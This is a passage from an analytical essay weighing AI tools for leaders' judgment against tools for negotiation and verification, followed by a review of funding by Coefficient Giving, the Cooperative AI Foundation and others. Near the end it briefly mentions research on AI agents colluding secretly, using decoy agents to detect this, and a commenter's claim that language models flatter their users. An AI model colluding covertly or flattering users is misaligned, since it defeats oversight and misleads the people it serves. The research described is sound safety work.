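| f rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| k rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.012 |

An increase in a, the chance that the principals consent, matters only when the other two steps succeed, which happens 42% of the time. An increase in f, the chance that the negotiators succeed, matters only when the principals consent and the parties keep their word, which happens 14% of the time. On these figures, work on negotiators is a better use of money only if raising a by ten points costs more than three times as much as raising f by ten points. Even raising f to 100% would increase the overall chance of success only to 14%, the same as raising a to one third.

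Measuring progress in steps of ten points favours a, however, because ten points is half of a's present value and only a sixth of f's. If raising each factor by a tenth of its value were equally hard, the two priorities would be equally good, since either step would raise the product by a tenth. None of the researchers below estimates how hard it is to raise either factor. The starting values are also guesses. In two of the experiments described earlier, AI agents agreed more than 95% of the time, which suggests a high f for simple tasks, but no experiment measured a.

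Work on judgment may also move a by less than ten points. Two governments usually have to authorise a deal. If their chances of doing so are 0.4 and 0.5, a is 0.2, and raising the second chance to 0.6 raises a only to 0.24. The overall gain is then 0.017, hardly more than the 0.014 from better negotiators. Similar arithmetic applies inside one government. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter described good epistemic outcomes as roughly the product of people's effort to understand and their ability to do so. An AI adviser mostly helps with ability. If only 40% of leaders want to know the truth, a better adviser won't help the other 60%.

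The result also depends on what the 0.2 describes. It may mean that any leader accepts a good offer one time in five, depending on the week's news. Cheap AI delegates could then keep trying, and five independent attempts would give about a 36% chance of at least one kept agreement. Or it may mean that only one leader in five would ever accept. Five attempts would then give about a 19% chance, and further attempts could not raise it above 20%.

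The three chances also affect one another. Inspection raises k, and it can also raise a by removing a reason to refuse to sign, as in the earlier example of two companies considering a pause. If inspection only raised k to 0.8, the gain would be 0.012, the smallest in the table. If it also raised a to 0.3, the chance of a kept agreement would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, a gain of 0.060. Verification is a coordination tool, but it may be one of the better ways to change a leader's answer, so a low a is not by itself a reason to favor epistemic tools.

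Persuasion can have the opposite side effect, because a leader whose advisers talked him into signing may be quicker to abandon the agreement. If the newly persuaded principals kept their agreements half as often as the others, raising a to 0.3 would add 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.021, which is half the gain in the table.

### How many people should build these tools

Forethought puts tools for judgment and tools for coordination in one programme because it thinks people have to identify the challenges ahead, coordinate on a strategy and then carry it out. It would like 30% of the existential-risk field to work on AI applications now, and thinks more than half could easily make sense by the time the applications are a big deal. The 30% includes people who would automate alignment research or build pandemic monitoring, so the figure doesn't show how Forethought would divide people between tools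 that advise leaders and tools that mediate between them.

Forethought's main reason for favouring this work is leverage, since a researcher who works out how to point AI systems at a problem can direct far more labour than their own. It also says that people in politics compete for a few important levers, while people building tools can work in parallel. That is a good reason to expect many people to find something useful to do, but a weaker reason to expect their tools to reach a president who is refusing a deal. The political levers may be crowded because they matter.

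80,000 Hours is more cautious. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, its guide for people choosing careers, Qureshi says she would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in the area and rates it "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. That would be 30% of a field of about a thousand people, and a smaller share of a larger field. Her reasons are that nobody yet knows which projects will help, some could do harm, and most openings require people to start something themselves. She adds that Forethought is more optimistic and may be right. Her guide draws extensively on Forethought's article, so their partial agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

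### Making society sensible enough to survive

Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, makes the largest claim for this kind of work. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it themselves, it will be because they were bad at acting together, steering their institutions or working out what was true. A society that was skilled enough at these things could remove most of the existential risk it creates, though the level of skill required may be high. Advanced AI will make large improvements in these skills possible, but it will also increase the danger. He concludes that reaching the required level might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, partly because a competent society could delay building systems that are hard to align.

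The first step is the weak one, because people can all want the world to survive and still disagree about how much risk to run. A chief executive might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for a large prize without wanting the catastrophe. Douglas concedes part of this, listing as one challenge that some people would knowingly gamble on misaligned AI if it might bring medical advances in time to save their families. He also warns that the easiest way for a society to become coherent is to fall under a dictator.

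Several replies to *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* question whether the level it describes exists or would be safe. One commenter thought that the work of improving a society's reasoning never ends, and Douglas agreed that the realistic goal is a point from which people can keep solving problems as they arise. Another asked why the result wouldn't be a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally, but mistaken about something important and hostile to each other. This is a fair worry, especially about coordination tools. An AI mediator that helps twenty ministries in one government agree doesn't make that government more willing to compromise with another, and may make it a more formidable opponent.

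A third commenter doubted the comparison with alignment, arguing that the US Federal Reserve pursues the goals Congress set for it and stays within the law. An AI system with the same powers that behaved as well, the commenter said, would count as a great success for alignment. Douglas answered that he hadn't meant to say which problem was harder. Elsewhere in the thread he stopped short of putting societal uplift first, calling it very hard, "but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs", and probably complementary to alignment.

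### When better information makes things worse

The supporter of these tools who doubted in 2026 that deliberation could rescue people without leverage also thought enthusiasts were too quick to treat the AI race as a misunderstanding. Some people in the race understand each other and want incompatible things, and some already profit from risks that fall on others. The example that most weakens the case for epistemic tools is a person who wants their own country to win but would rather everyone died than see a rival win.

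Numbers show how odd such a leader's response to good advice can be. Suppose he values victory at 1, everyone's death at 0.5 and defeat at 0. A race kills everyone with probability r, and otherwise he wins it with probability 0.4. Racing is then worth

0.5r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.1r

to him, so it becomes more attractive as it becomes more dangerous. If he believes that r is 5%, racing is worth 0.405 and he would accept a compromise worth 0.42. If an honest forecaster convinces him that r is 50%, racing is worth 0.45 and he turns the same compromise down. For a leader who values everyone's death at −2, the same forecast lowers the worth of racing from 0.28 to −0.8, and he would accept almost anything.

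The forecaster helps with the second leader but does damage with the first. A negotiator could help with the first leader by finding terms he values at more than 0.45. Cases of real conflict therefore weaken the case for improving judgment more than the case for improving coordination, provided a bargaining range exists. The number of leaders who resemble the first is unknown, but even a few could matter if they governed countries with advanced AI.

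The same writer noted that false beliefs can hold a group together, and that its members will resist anyone who tries to correct them. They may be sensible to distrust a flawless case for a strange conclusion, because skilful arguments have misled people before.

One less gloomy reply expressed the hope that most partisans are driven by fear, concern and loyalty, and that in healthier conditions they could accept arrangements that let each side live its own way. The commenter thought that people willing to gamble everyone else's lives would have to lose the political contest. This answer relies on others to restrain those people instead of persuading them, so it calls for institutional checks. Forethought itself accepts that very deep disagreements about values might remain in a society that used all its tools.

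### Officials, the public or stronger machines

Anyone who works on improving judgment has to choose whose judgment to improve. One commenter in the 2026 discussion thought it hopeless to make the general public reasonable about AI or to build strong democratic oversight, and advised focusing on the executive branch and individual members of Congress. As evidence, the commenter said that alarming AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos had made the US executive branch take AI seriously without the public doing so first. This fits the model, since a few dozen people largely determine a.

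The writer replied that democratic oversight was harder to achieve but should not be abandoned, and would accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to avoid a period of near-dictatorship. The commenter worried less about concentrated power, arguing that most people have some altruism and that truly callous rulers are rare. Blattman's and Weeks's work on unchecked rulers, described earlier, suggests more reason to worry. Privately briefing a ruler who remains unchecked might improve his information but preserve the conditions that made it bad.

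Others doubt that today's AI can do much to improve anyone's judgment. One commenter on Douglas's post said that someone hearing about the internet in 1980 would have expected it to transform cooperation and sensible decision-making, but that it did both good and harm. The commenter thought the language models of mid-2025 would probably do the same, but was more hopeful about systems that could outperform the best human negotiators and politicians, if their makers could show that the systems weren't secretly serving the makers' interests.

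Douglas also expected mixed effects, but thought AI differed from the internet in ways that helped. He argued that the heads of AI companies worry more about causing extinction than the heads of social media companies worry about doing ordinary harm, and that a small number of people hold most of the power over AI. He also suspected that existing models were good enough for the tools that everyone would need to use. The uses that might require stronger models, such as international coordination and oversight of AI companies, involve few users and so could spread quickly. A commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, responding to another writer's proposal, likewise saw no need to wait for general-purpose AI and objected to treating personal delegates as the main form of help.

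The most pessimistic view is that better judgment would arrive too late or reach too few leaders. An AI system able to transform how governments reason would have to plan better than people do, so it would already be dangerous. And a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were sensible. If ten companies could each cause one, and excellent advice made each independently 90% likely to hold back, all ten would hold back only about 35% of the time. This supports pairing good advice with rules that bind companies that ignore it. It also implies that improving one company's judgment does little unless the others improve too.

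### Teaching AI systems to bargain with each other

Two organisations work on how AI systems behave when they deal with one another, a part of the problem that improving leaders' judgment doesn't address. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, including suffering on a huge scale. Its *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* explains when such work is worth doing. Here AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems powerful enough to fight catastrophic conflicts.

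Two conditions must hold. The first is that such systems won't always avoid conflicts that are bad for them. Very capable systems might avoid some conflicts by revealing private information or making promises that others can rely on. But early competitive pressure could make it risky to adopt the technology this requires, and some of the necessary computations may be too hard. Disclosure and promises alone also can't prevent conflicts caused by incompatible commitments or by a system that has developed a preference for harming others.

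The second condition is that making the systems faithful to their users is either not enough to solve the problem or not needed to solve it. A company could lock in a system whose design can't handle bargaining well. A system might unintentionally distort what its users want, or a disaster could leave people unable to step in when a faithful system misunderstands them. In each case, faithful systems could end up in a war that none of their users would endorse after thinking it over.

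The Center's argument explicitly leaves out problems that come purely from human motivation, such as leaders ordering their systems into clearly unjustified conflicts. It therefore doesn't rebut the objection that leaders may refuse to compromise, but it does show that work would remain even if they were willing. The Center treats its conditions as a description of what is possible, and expects the main disagreement to be about how likely and how large each kind of conflict is. It gives no figures for either.

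Some of this research overlaps with work on judgment. The Center suggests ways to learn people's preferences that account for biases such as the "fixed-pie error", the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. An AI delegate that took a biased leader's instructions literally would copy his mistake, but one that recognised the bias could ask whether he would give up something he cares little about to gain something he cares about a great deal.

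The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the center is drafting policies for AI companies to make their systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. These change how delegates bargain so that no side ends up worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose A and B tell their delegates to bargain as if failure still meant war, but to settle any failure with the weighted coin toss described earlier, which gives A a 0.6 chance of the prize. The delegates still reach the same deals, and whenever they would have fought, A and B each expect 0.1 more.

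This leaves a, f and k unchanged and makes failure less harmful. A leader who thinks any concession shameful might agree to it, because his bargaining position stays the same. A leader who gains 0.25 from the fighting itself would still prefer war, and the loser of the toss may still refuse to hand over the prize. If the delegates bargain harder because failure no longer frightens them, the talks will fail more often and the guarantee will no longer hold. The Center has studied why systems wouldn't use these improvements by default, and when efforts to promote them would undermine them.

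The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation among people, machines and institutions. According to Escape the City's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a recruitment profile, it regards many threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, as problems of cooperation that AI may solve or make worse. It chooses projects by their importance, whether others would do them anyway, and how much progress is possible. It favours skills that raise everyone's welfare over skills equally useful for deceit or coercion, and it also funds research on whether the first can be developed without the second.

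The Cooperative AI Foundation's work concerns people as well as machines. Its report on a 2025 retreat, *What would success look like?*, is about AI tools that help citizens deliberate. Participants wanted to start with low-stakes uses and move to high-stakes ones as the tools gained support, with trials in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia. They warned that fanatical or malevolent people might use the tools, and that the tools might strengthen authoritarian regimes.

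### Tractability, speed, misuse and the market

Qureshi comes closest to a systematic comparison, but she tests both kinds of tool together. Separating them and adding research on how AI systems bargain allows a rough comparison.

| | Tools for judgment | Tools for negotiation and verification | Research on AI systems' own bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | One government can adopt them alone | Usually needs every party's consent | Needs AI companies to adopt the results |
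| Speed | Good forecasts exist, trust in them lags | Negotiators exist, verification equipment doesn't | Has to be ready before companies hand decisions over |
| Misuse | Persuasion, or an advantage for one side | Cartels, coups and threats | Threats, or collusion against people |
| Will the market build it? | Forecasts for traders, yes | Tools for business deals, yes | Ordinary reliability, probably |

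A minister can consult an AI forecaster without asking anyone abroad, while a mediator is useless until both sides trust it. If each of two governments has an independent 50% chance of adopting a tool, there is a 75% chance that at least one adopts the forecaster but only a 25% chance that both accept the mediator. However, a forecaster used by only one side can make agreement harder. Builders can start on either tool without permission, which Forethought and Qureshi both count as an advantage over slowing AI down. But Douglas expects adoption to be most difficult in international coordination and democratic oversight, where it would matter most. The 2026 essay expresses doubt that even a very successful start-up would change much in these areas, since their processes are designed to resist fashions in technology.

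Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes paths that differ in what AI changes first. On one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces far more capable systems. Leaders would then face the danger with today's institutions and habits, and Forethought would give priority to automating safety research and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown. On another, AI first becomes part of how people find information and make decisions. Coordination on a much larger scale might then become feasible, and plans that assume today's decision-making would become obsolete.

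On the sudden path, there would be little time to change leaders' minds, so inspection equipment and draft agreements prepared in advance would be worth more. On the slower path, work on judgment would have time to take effect and would make later coordination easier. Forethought isn't convinced by the case for concentrating on the sudden path and thinks it would be good to have better epistemic infrastructure early. But it counts changes in how people coordinate as part of that infrastructure, so its view doesn't favor judgment over coordination. One participant in a discussion of the pessimists' argument estimated that change would take at least about three years, since large institutions hardly change faster than that even with AI's help. The Cooperative AI Foundation looks for improvements over 10 to 20 years or more that wouldn't happen without it, and these may come too late if leaders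 must decide sooner.

On misuse, Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failure to cooperate. She concludes that the tools will prevent more harm than they enable, though not in every case. Her guess is less reassuring about leaders than about the public, because leaders can benefit from a conflict without being malicious. Access will also be unequal. Systems that turn computing power into better decisions help those with the most computing power, and a government that got superior strategic advice first could use it to entrench itself without outsiders knowing. Defenders have one advantage, since checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than designing one that doesn't. This helps only if the proposal is public and they know what to look for.

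Epistemic tools could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Qureshi worries that work on forecasting may improve an AI system's planning, and considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools for strategy or persuasion. A leader deciding whether to refuse a deal needs strategic advice more than fact-checking, so the safest tools may be among the less useful ones for that decision.

Traders will pay for forecasts, but few customers will pay to know how a treaty would work out or to reason better about ethics. Waiting for companies to build everything could delay the tools until the danger arrives. Qureshi compares this with the mRNA vaccines, which came only in late 2020 although their underlying technology was proven in the mid-2000s. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* offers guidelines for avoiding projects that commercial products or general progress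 in AI will soon overtake. By that standard, a better general forecaster is a poor choice for a charity, unlike the confidential monitoring discussed earlier. Research on rare, catastrophic bargaining failures may also need outside support, because a company whose agents negotiate supply contracts well has little commercial reason to prepare them for an ultimatum between states.

The market won't necessarily build the good version either. A commenter on Douglas's post remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative until companies began measuring how often people came back and found that anger brought them back more. The commenter thought language models were starting to follow the same pattern by flattering their users.

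## What funders have paid for

Grants are further evidence of how people weigh work on leaders' judgment against work on coordination, because a funder can't spend the same dollar on both. The record is patchy because most published figures are plans or upper limits, and one large fund closed while it was still choosing its last grants.

### Coefficient Giving and its Forecasting Fund

The largest identifiable spending on improving judgment came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It set up its Forecasting Fund to bring explicit probabilities into fields such as national security and public health, where officials often rely on intuition. The fund paid for forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to promote forecasts for high-stakes decisions. A commenter on an effective altruism forum put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

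In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that it had invited proposals for AI systems that forecast or help people reason soundly. It planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. Reviewers would consider how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions if it did.

The decision-makers Coefficient Giving had in mind included legislators, senior officials and business executives. On catastrophic risks, they also included scientists at AI and biotech firms and the policymakers who decide on regulations and treaties. Roughly the same people would have to authorise an agreement to slow AI. Applicants could strengthen a proposal by showing that such people wanted the tool, but this wasn't required, so a team with a more accurate forecasting tool could have won a grant even if no minister had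 asked for it.

The funder expected to support more forecasting projects than reasoning projects because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted from the forecasting projects. The only part of the call close to coordination was a request for "arbitrators", tools that help opponents in a debate understand each other. One version would read an argument and suggest bets the two sides could make about it. Two governments could use it to find a future event that would settle their disagreement, but they would still have to negotiate.

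Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications in early February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either announcement.

Since the closure, Coefficient Giving has continued to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March, after the wind-down began, a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, still listed forecasting and AI for epistemics among the subjects on which the funder would support courses and conferences (*Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Some recipients, however, lost funding. Sempere (2026) disclosed in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that a grant related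 to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed. A critic of the field guessed that Coefficient Giving would still make at least $5 million of forecasting grants a year in 2026 and 2027, a little under a third of the 2025 figure.

### Whether forecasting earned its money

That critic had published the sharpest case against these grants. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year, so he thought he would gain status if people found forecasting useful. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for Metaculus. The figure was an impression, and he later said he might add up the grants. It also included investments in companies, which, unlike grants, can return money.

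He argued that funders who make risky bets in the hope of rare large successes must stop when the successes don't come. He saw no results from forecasting comparable to those of other effective altruist projects, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He also thought that if forecasts were so useful, funders would have paid teams to answer important questions, but most of the money went to platforms and software. He thought the grants continued because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, a game that makes its players feel productive.

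Similar doubts predated the closure. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, the post announcing the forecasting programme, called two of the platforms the programme supported underwhelming for their cost, based on what was public. The commenter acknowledged that private influence on decision-makers might make up for this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, disclosing that he also co-founded the institute. Besides giving the partly confidential examples of influence described earlier, he argued that the cost of forecasting work should be compared with that of think tanks and organisations such as Our World in Data, which publish information for everyone, rather than malaria charities. He also argued that the benefits of such work are widely spread and hard to count. He admitted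 that most attempts to evaluate think tanks had disappointed him too, so his comparison offers a reason for the lack of visible results but no evidence that there were any.

His other argument was that governments and philanthropists spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, and that a very small fraction of this is a reasonable price for knowing whose beliefs to trust. If the total is $3 billion a year, the fund's $15.9 million is about 0.5% of it, and would pay for itself if forecasts made the rest of the spending slightly more than 0.5% more effective. This assumes that the people who spend the $3 billion use the forecasts.

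A reader objected that the reply would be nearly empty without its examples about AI, and that forecasting should therefore meet the higher standard of competing with every other way of making AI safer. The chief executive broadly accepted the comparison and said that most of the institute's funding had gone to work on AI or on automating forecasts. Another commenter welcomed the move of Coefficient Giving's remaining grants into other funds, because a forecasting project would presumably now have to meet the standards of the fund that paid for it.

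The chief executive also wrote that the field's impact "has been far from the dream I've long had for it". He was unsure whether future work would have enough impact, but hoped that AI would make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. This is a reason to want an outside assessment, but the public doesn't have one. The institute showed its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to judge how valuable the cases were. Coefficient Giving, which had commissioned some of the institute's research, then closed its forecasting fund without explanation but kept making some forecasting grants. Outsiders can't tell from this how valuable the confidential evidence was.

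The researcher from the social science forecasting platform, mentioned earlier, suggested combining private examples into a rough estimate. The organisations she could think of that were interested in forecasts spend over $100 billion a year between them. Suppose that forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 1% more effective. The benefit is then

$100 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = $10 million a year.

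A 5% improvement would be worth $50 million, and a 0.1% improvement would be worth $1 million. Whether forecasting is worth its cost therefore depends on two percentages that nobody has measured. The critic distrusted such estimates because people are bad at judging small percentages. The researcher replied that an organisation could track the first percentage by counting the money that passes through teams that consult forecasts.

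### Paying for accuracy when nobody listens

The founder of two companies that sell forecasting software said that no client had left because the forecasts were inaccurate. Over 20 years the companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. Clients left because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results. A manager who acted on an unwelcome forecast would have had to admit a mistake or give up some control.

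According to the founder, funders kept paying for accuracy, platforms, benchmarks and tournaments because such work is easy to measure and ends in a finished product. Almost nobody paid for the harder task of building forecasts into decisions, for instance by having leaders agree in advance how a forecast would change what they do. That task is also expensive. A company that wants to work with a US federal agency needs former senior officials to make introductions, then months to negotiate a contract, and it may not be possible to reach one. The founder thought $8 million would not cover much of this work.

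The founder also has something to sell, since the companies are moving towards this kind of service. But the account fits the earlier point that a leader's trust in a forecast can matter more than its accuracy. Most of the money labelled as spending on judgment seems to have gone to better forecasts, and little to earning leaders' trust in them. If so, the lack of visible results from $100 million is weak evidence that leaders' judgment can't be improved, because funders mostly paid for something other than improving it.

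### Money for coordination and for mixed projects

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, funded both priorities through a 12-week programme for people building AI tools for coordination and epistemics, held from 14 July to 3 October 2025. According to its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, each fellow would receive $25,000 to $50,000, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts, and would present the results to possible funders at the end. The stipend is equivalent to about $108,000 to $217,000 a year. Stipends for twenty fellows would have cost $0.5 million to $1 million, about as much as one of the larger grants in Coefficient Giving's call.

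One fellow, Gordon Brander, used AI coding assistants to build a scenario planning tool. A user answers questions about a possible future and receives an analysis of the forces shaping it and how they connect. Sempere, who met Brander at the fellowship, said the first version "blew my mind". The tool resembles the scenario planning that Forethought proposed for leaders, and it counts as work on judgment rather than AI coordination.

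Replying to a newsletter reader, Forethought reported that several projects from the fellowship were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support. Nobody had yet decided whether to hold more fellowships. Support after the programme matters more than the stipends, because fellows can build a prototype in 12 weeks but need longer to win a ministry's trust. Another founder in the field warned that it is easy to start many such organisations that then cannot find funding.

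The Cooperative AI Foundation focuses its spending more narrowly on coordination. One of its first grants, listed on its website, gave $500,000 over 2021–2025 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the decision theory and game theory behind cooperation between AI systems. The foundation also supports doctoral students, and chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants (about 6%), according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). Those it ranked in the top 1% can also receive up to $40,000 a year in living expenses for up to three years.

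Most of the 14 fellows study how AI agents deal with one another. One will look inside models for the computations that let agents coordinate secretly, and another will plant decoy agents in a simulated research team to see whether the others try to collude with them. At least three work on how AI could help people deliberate or reach consensus. One fellow thinks aligning the owners of AI with everyone else is more pressing than making AI serve humanity. Institutional checks are meant to align those owners, but his research is mainly about something else.

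In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, announced up to $10 million for researchers (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). This is the largest single sum for coordination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The full $10 million would cover 10 of the larger grants or 33 of the smaller ones at their maximum size.

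The funders acted because, although one organisation usually runs all the AI agents in a system today, agents acting for different people or organisations are starting to interact on shared networks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe on its own is not enough in such networks. Applicants could study the collective risks or, according to the University at Albany's listing *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, develop tools for monitoring and governing these systems.

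This kind of coordination is different from helping two presidents agree. A researcher could use the money to learn why a thousand trading agents crash a market and still learn nothing about why a government refuses a treaty. The results would still matter if leaders one day let AI delegates negotiate for them. A laboratory and a government agency also had practical reasons to fund the work, since both would have to deal with accidents the agents caused.

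### Is money now pouring in?

By 2026 some people were saying that a lot of money was going into this area, and a few figures support that. The joint call offered 20 times as much as the Carnegie Mellon grant. Applications for the doctoral fellowship had risen by 35% in a year. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* reports that the Cosmos Institute supported 80 new projects, including one group of projects on AI for truth-seeking and another on tools that help people practise their own judgment.

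The largest sums go to causes other than leaders' judgment or AI coordination. The OpenAI Foundation will invest at least $1 billion over the next year in curing diseases, jobs and economic effects, "AI resilience" and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). It had already given $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. Some of the resilience spending might reach projects on judgment or coordination, but none of the listed purposes is about how leaders make decisions.

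Small organisations in the field had not noticed a large increase in funding. The founder of a nonprofit that had spent seven years building estimation software for researchers put it into maintenance mode in 2026 and took a job at Google DeepMind. The founder had found it hard to raise even amounts well below $1 million, and noted that two funders interested in such work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had both closed fairly quickly. New donors with money from Anthropic might change this, but the founder hadn't yet seen it happen. Large sums were going into AI philanthropy in general, and perhaps into research on AI agents, but the evidence doesn't show the same for tools that help leaders think or negotiate.

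### What the amounts can and can't show

The table mixes money that funders paid with money they only planned to pay, so its rows can't be added up.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Forecasting Fund | Forecasting platforms, research and tools | $15.9 million granted, by one commenter's figure | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | 2025–26 |
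| Future of Life Foundation | AI tools for judgment and coordination | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Carnegie Mellon laboratory | $500,000 | 2021–25 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Living expenses for top doctoral fellows | Up to $40,000 a year each | From 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and partners | Safety of interacting AI agents | Up to $10 million | 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes | At least $1 billion pledged | 2026–27 |

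Funders have given similar amounts specifically to judgment and to coordination, and both amounts are tiny compared with the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. Nothing in this funding suggests that any funder compared the two priorities and chose one. Coefficient Giving compared forecasting projects with each other, the partners in the joint call compared proposals on AI agents, and the Future of Life Foundation chose not to separate the two priorities.

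A funder may also spend more on one priority only because it received more good proposals for it. Suppose a funder values both priorities equally, sets aside $10 million for each and pays $500,000 per project. If it receives 20 good proposals on forecasting and only five on negotiation, it spends $10 million on the first and $2.5 million on the second. Someone who saw only the spending would think the funder favored forecasting four to one.

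Good applicants seem to be scarcer for some kinds of work than for others. With 240 people competing for 14 places, the Cooperative AI Foundation probably turned away some good researchers. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked donors for $3.9 million because the organisation had strong candidates and might not be able to afford all those it wanted. A 2026 budget of $5.1 million instead of $4.1 million would have paid for about three more people. But for some problems in AI safety, Coefficient Giving was looking for founders to start new organisations, which suggests that money was not the main shortage there. The people needed for an organisation that two rival governments would trust to inspect their data centres are much harder to find than a programmer who can build a forecasting tool in a few months.

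The cost of the work also distorts the comparison. Plan A's first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, so a charity with $10 million might fund something cheaper even if it thought verification was the most important work. The lack of a large verification grant in the table is therefore weak evidence of how much funders value it.

Legal limits can also make grants a poor guide to what grantmakers want. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained that many of the most exciting grants were difficult for the charity that housed the fund. These grants went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy and advocacy. They took up a disproportionate share of the charity's time and carried risks for it, and the manager gradually stopped considering some of them. Work on institutional checks often means campaigning for a law or advising a legislature, so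 legal limits probably restrict it more than they restrict work on forecasting software.

Funders may also be waiting. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI automates research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly, so building them will no longer be the hard part. A donor who believes this might hold money back for a year or two, then spend it on persuading governments to use the tools. Until then, the donor's spending records would suggest indifference. The risk is that leaders make the important decisions before the money arrives.
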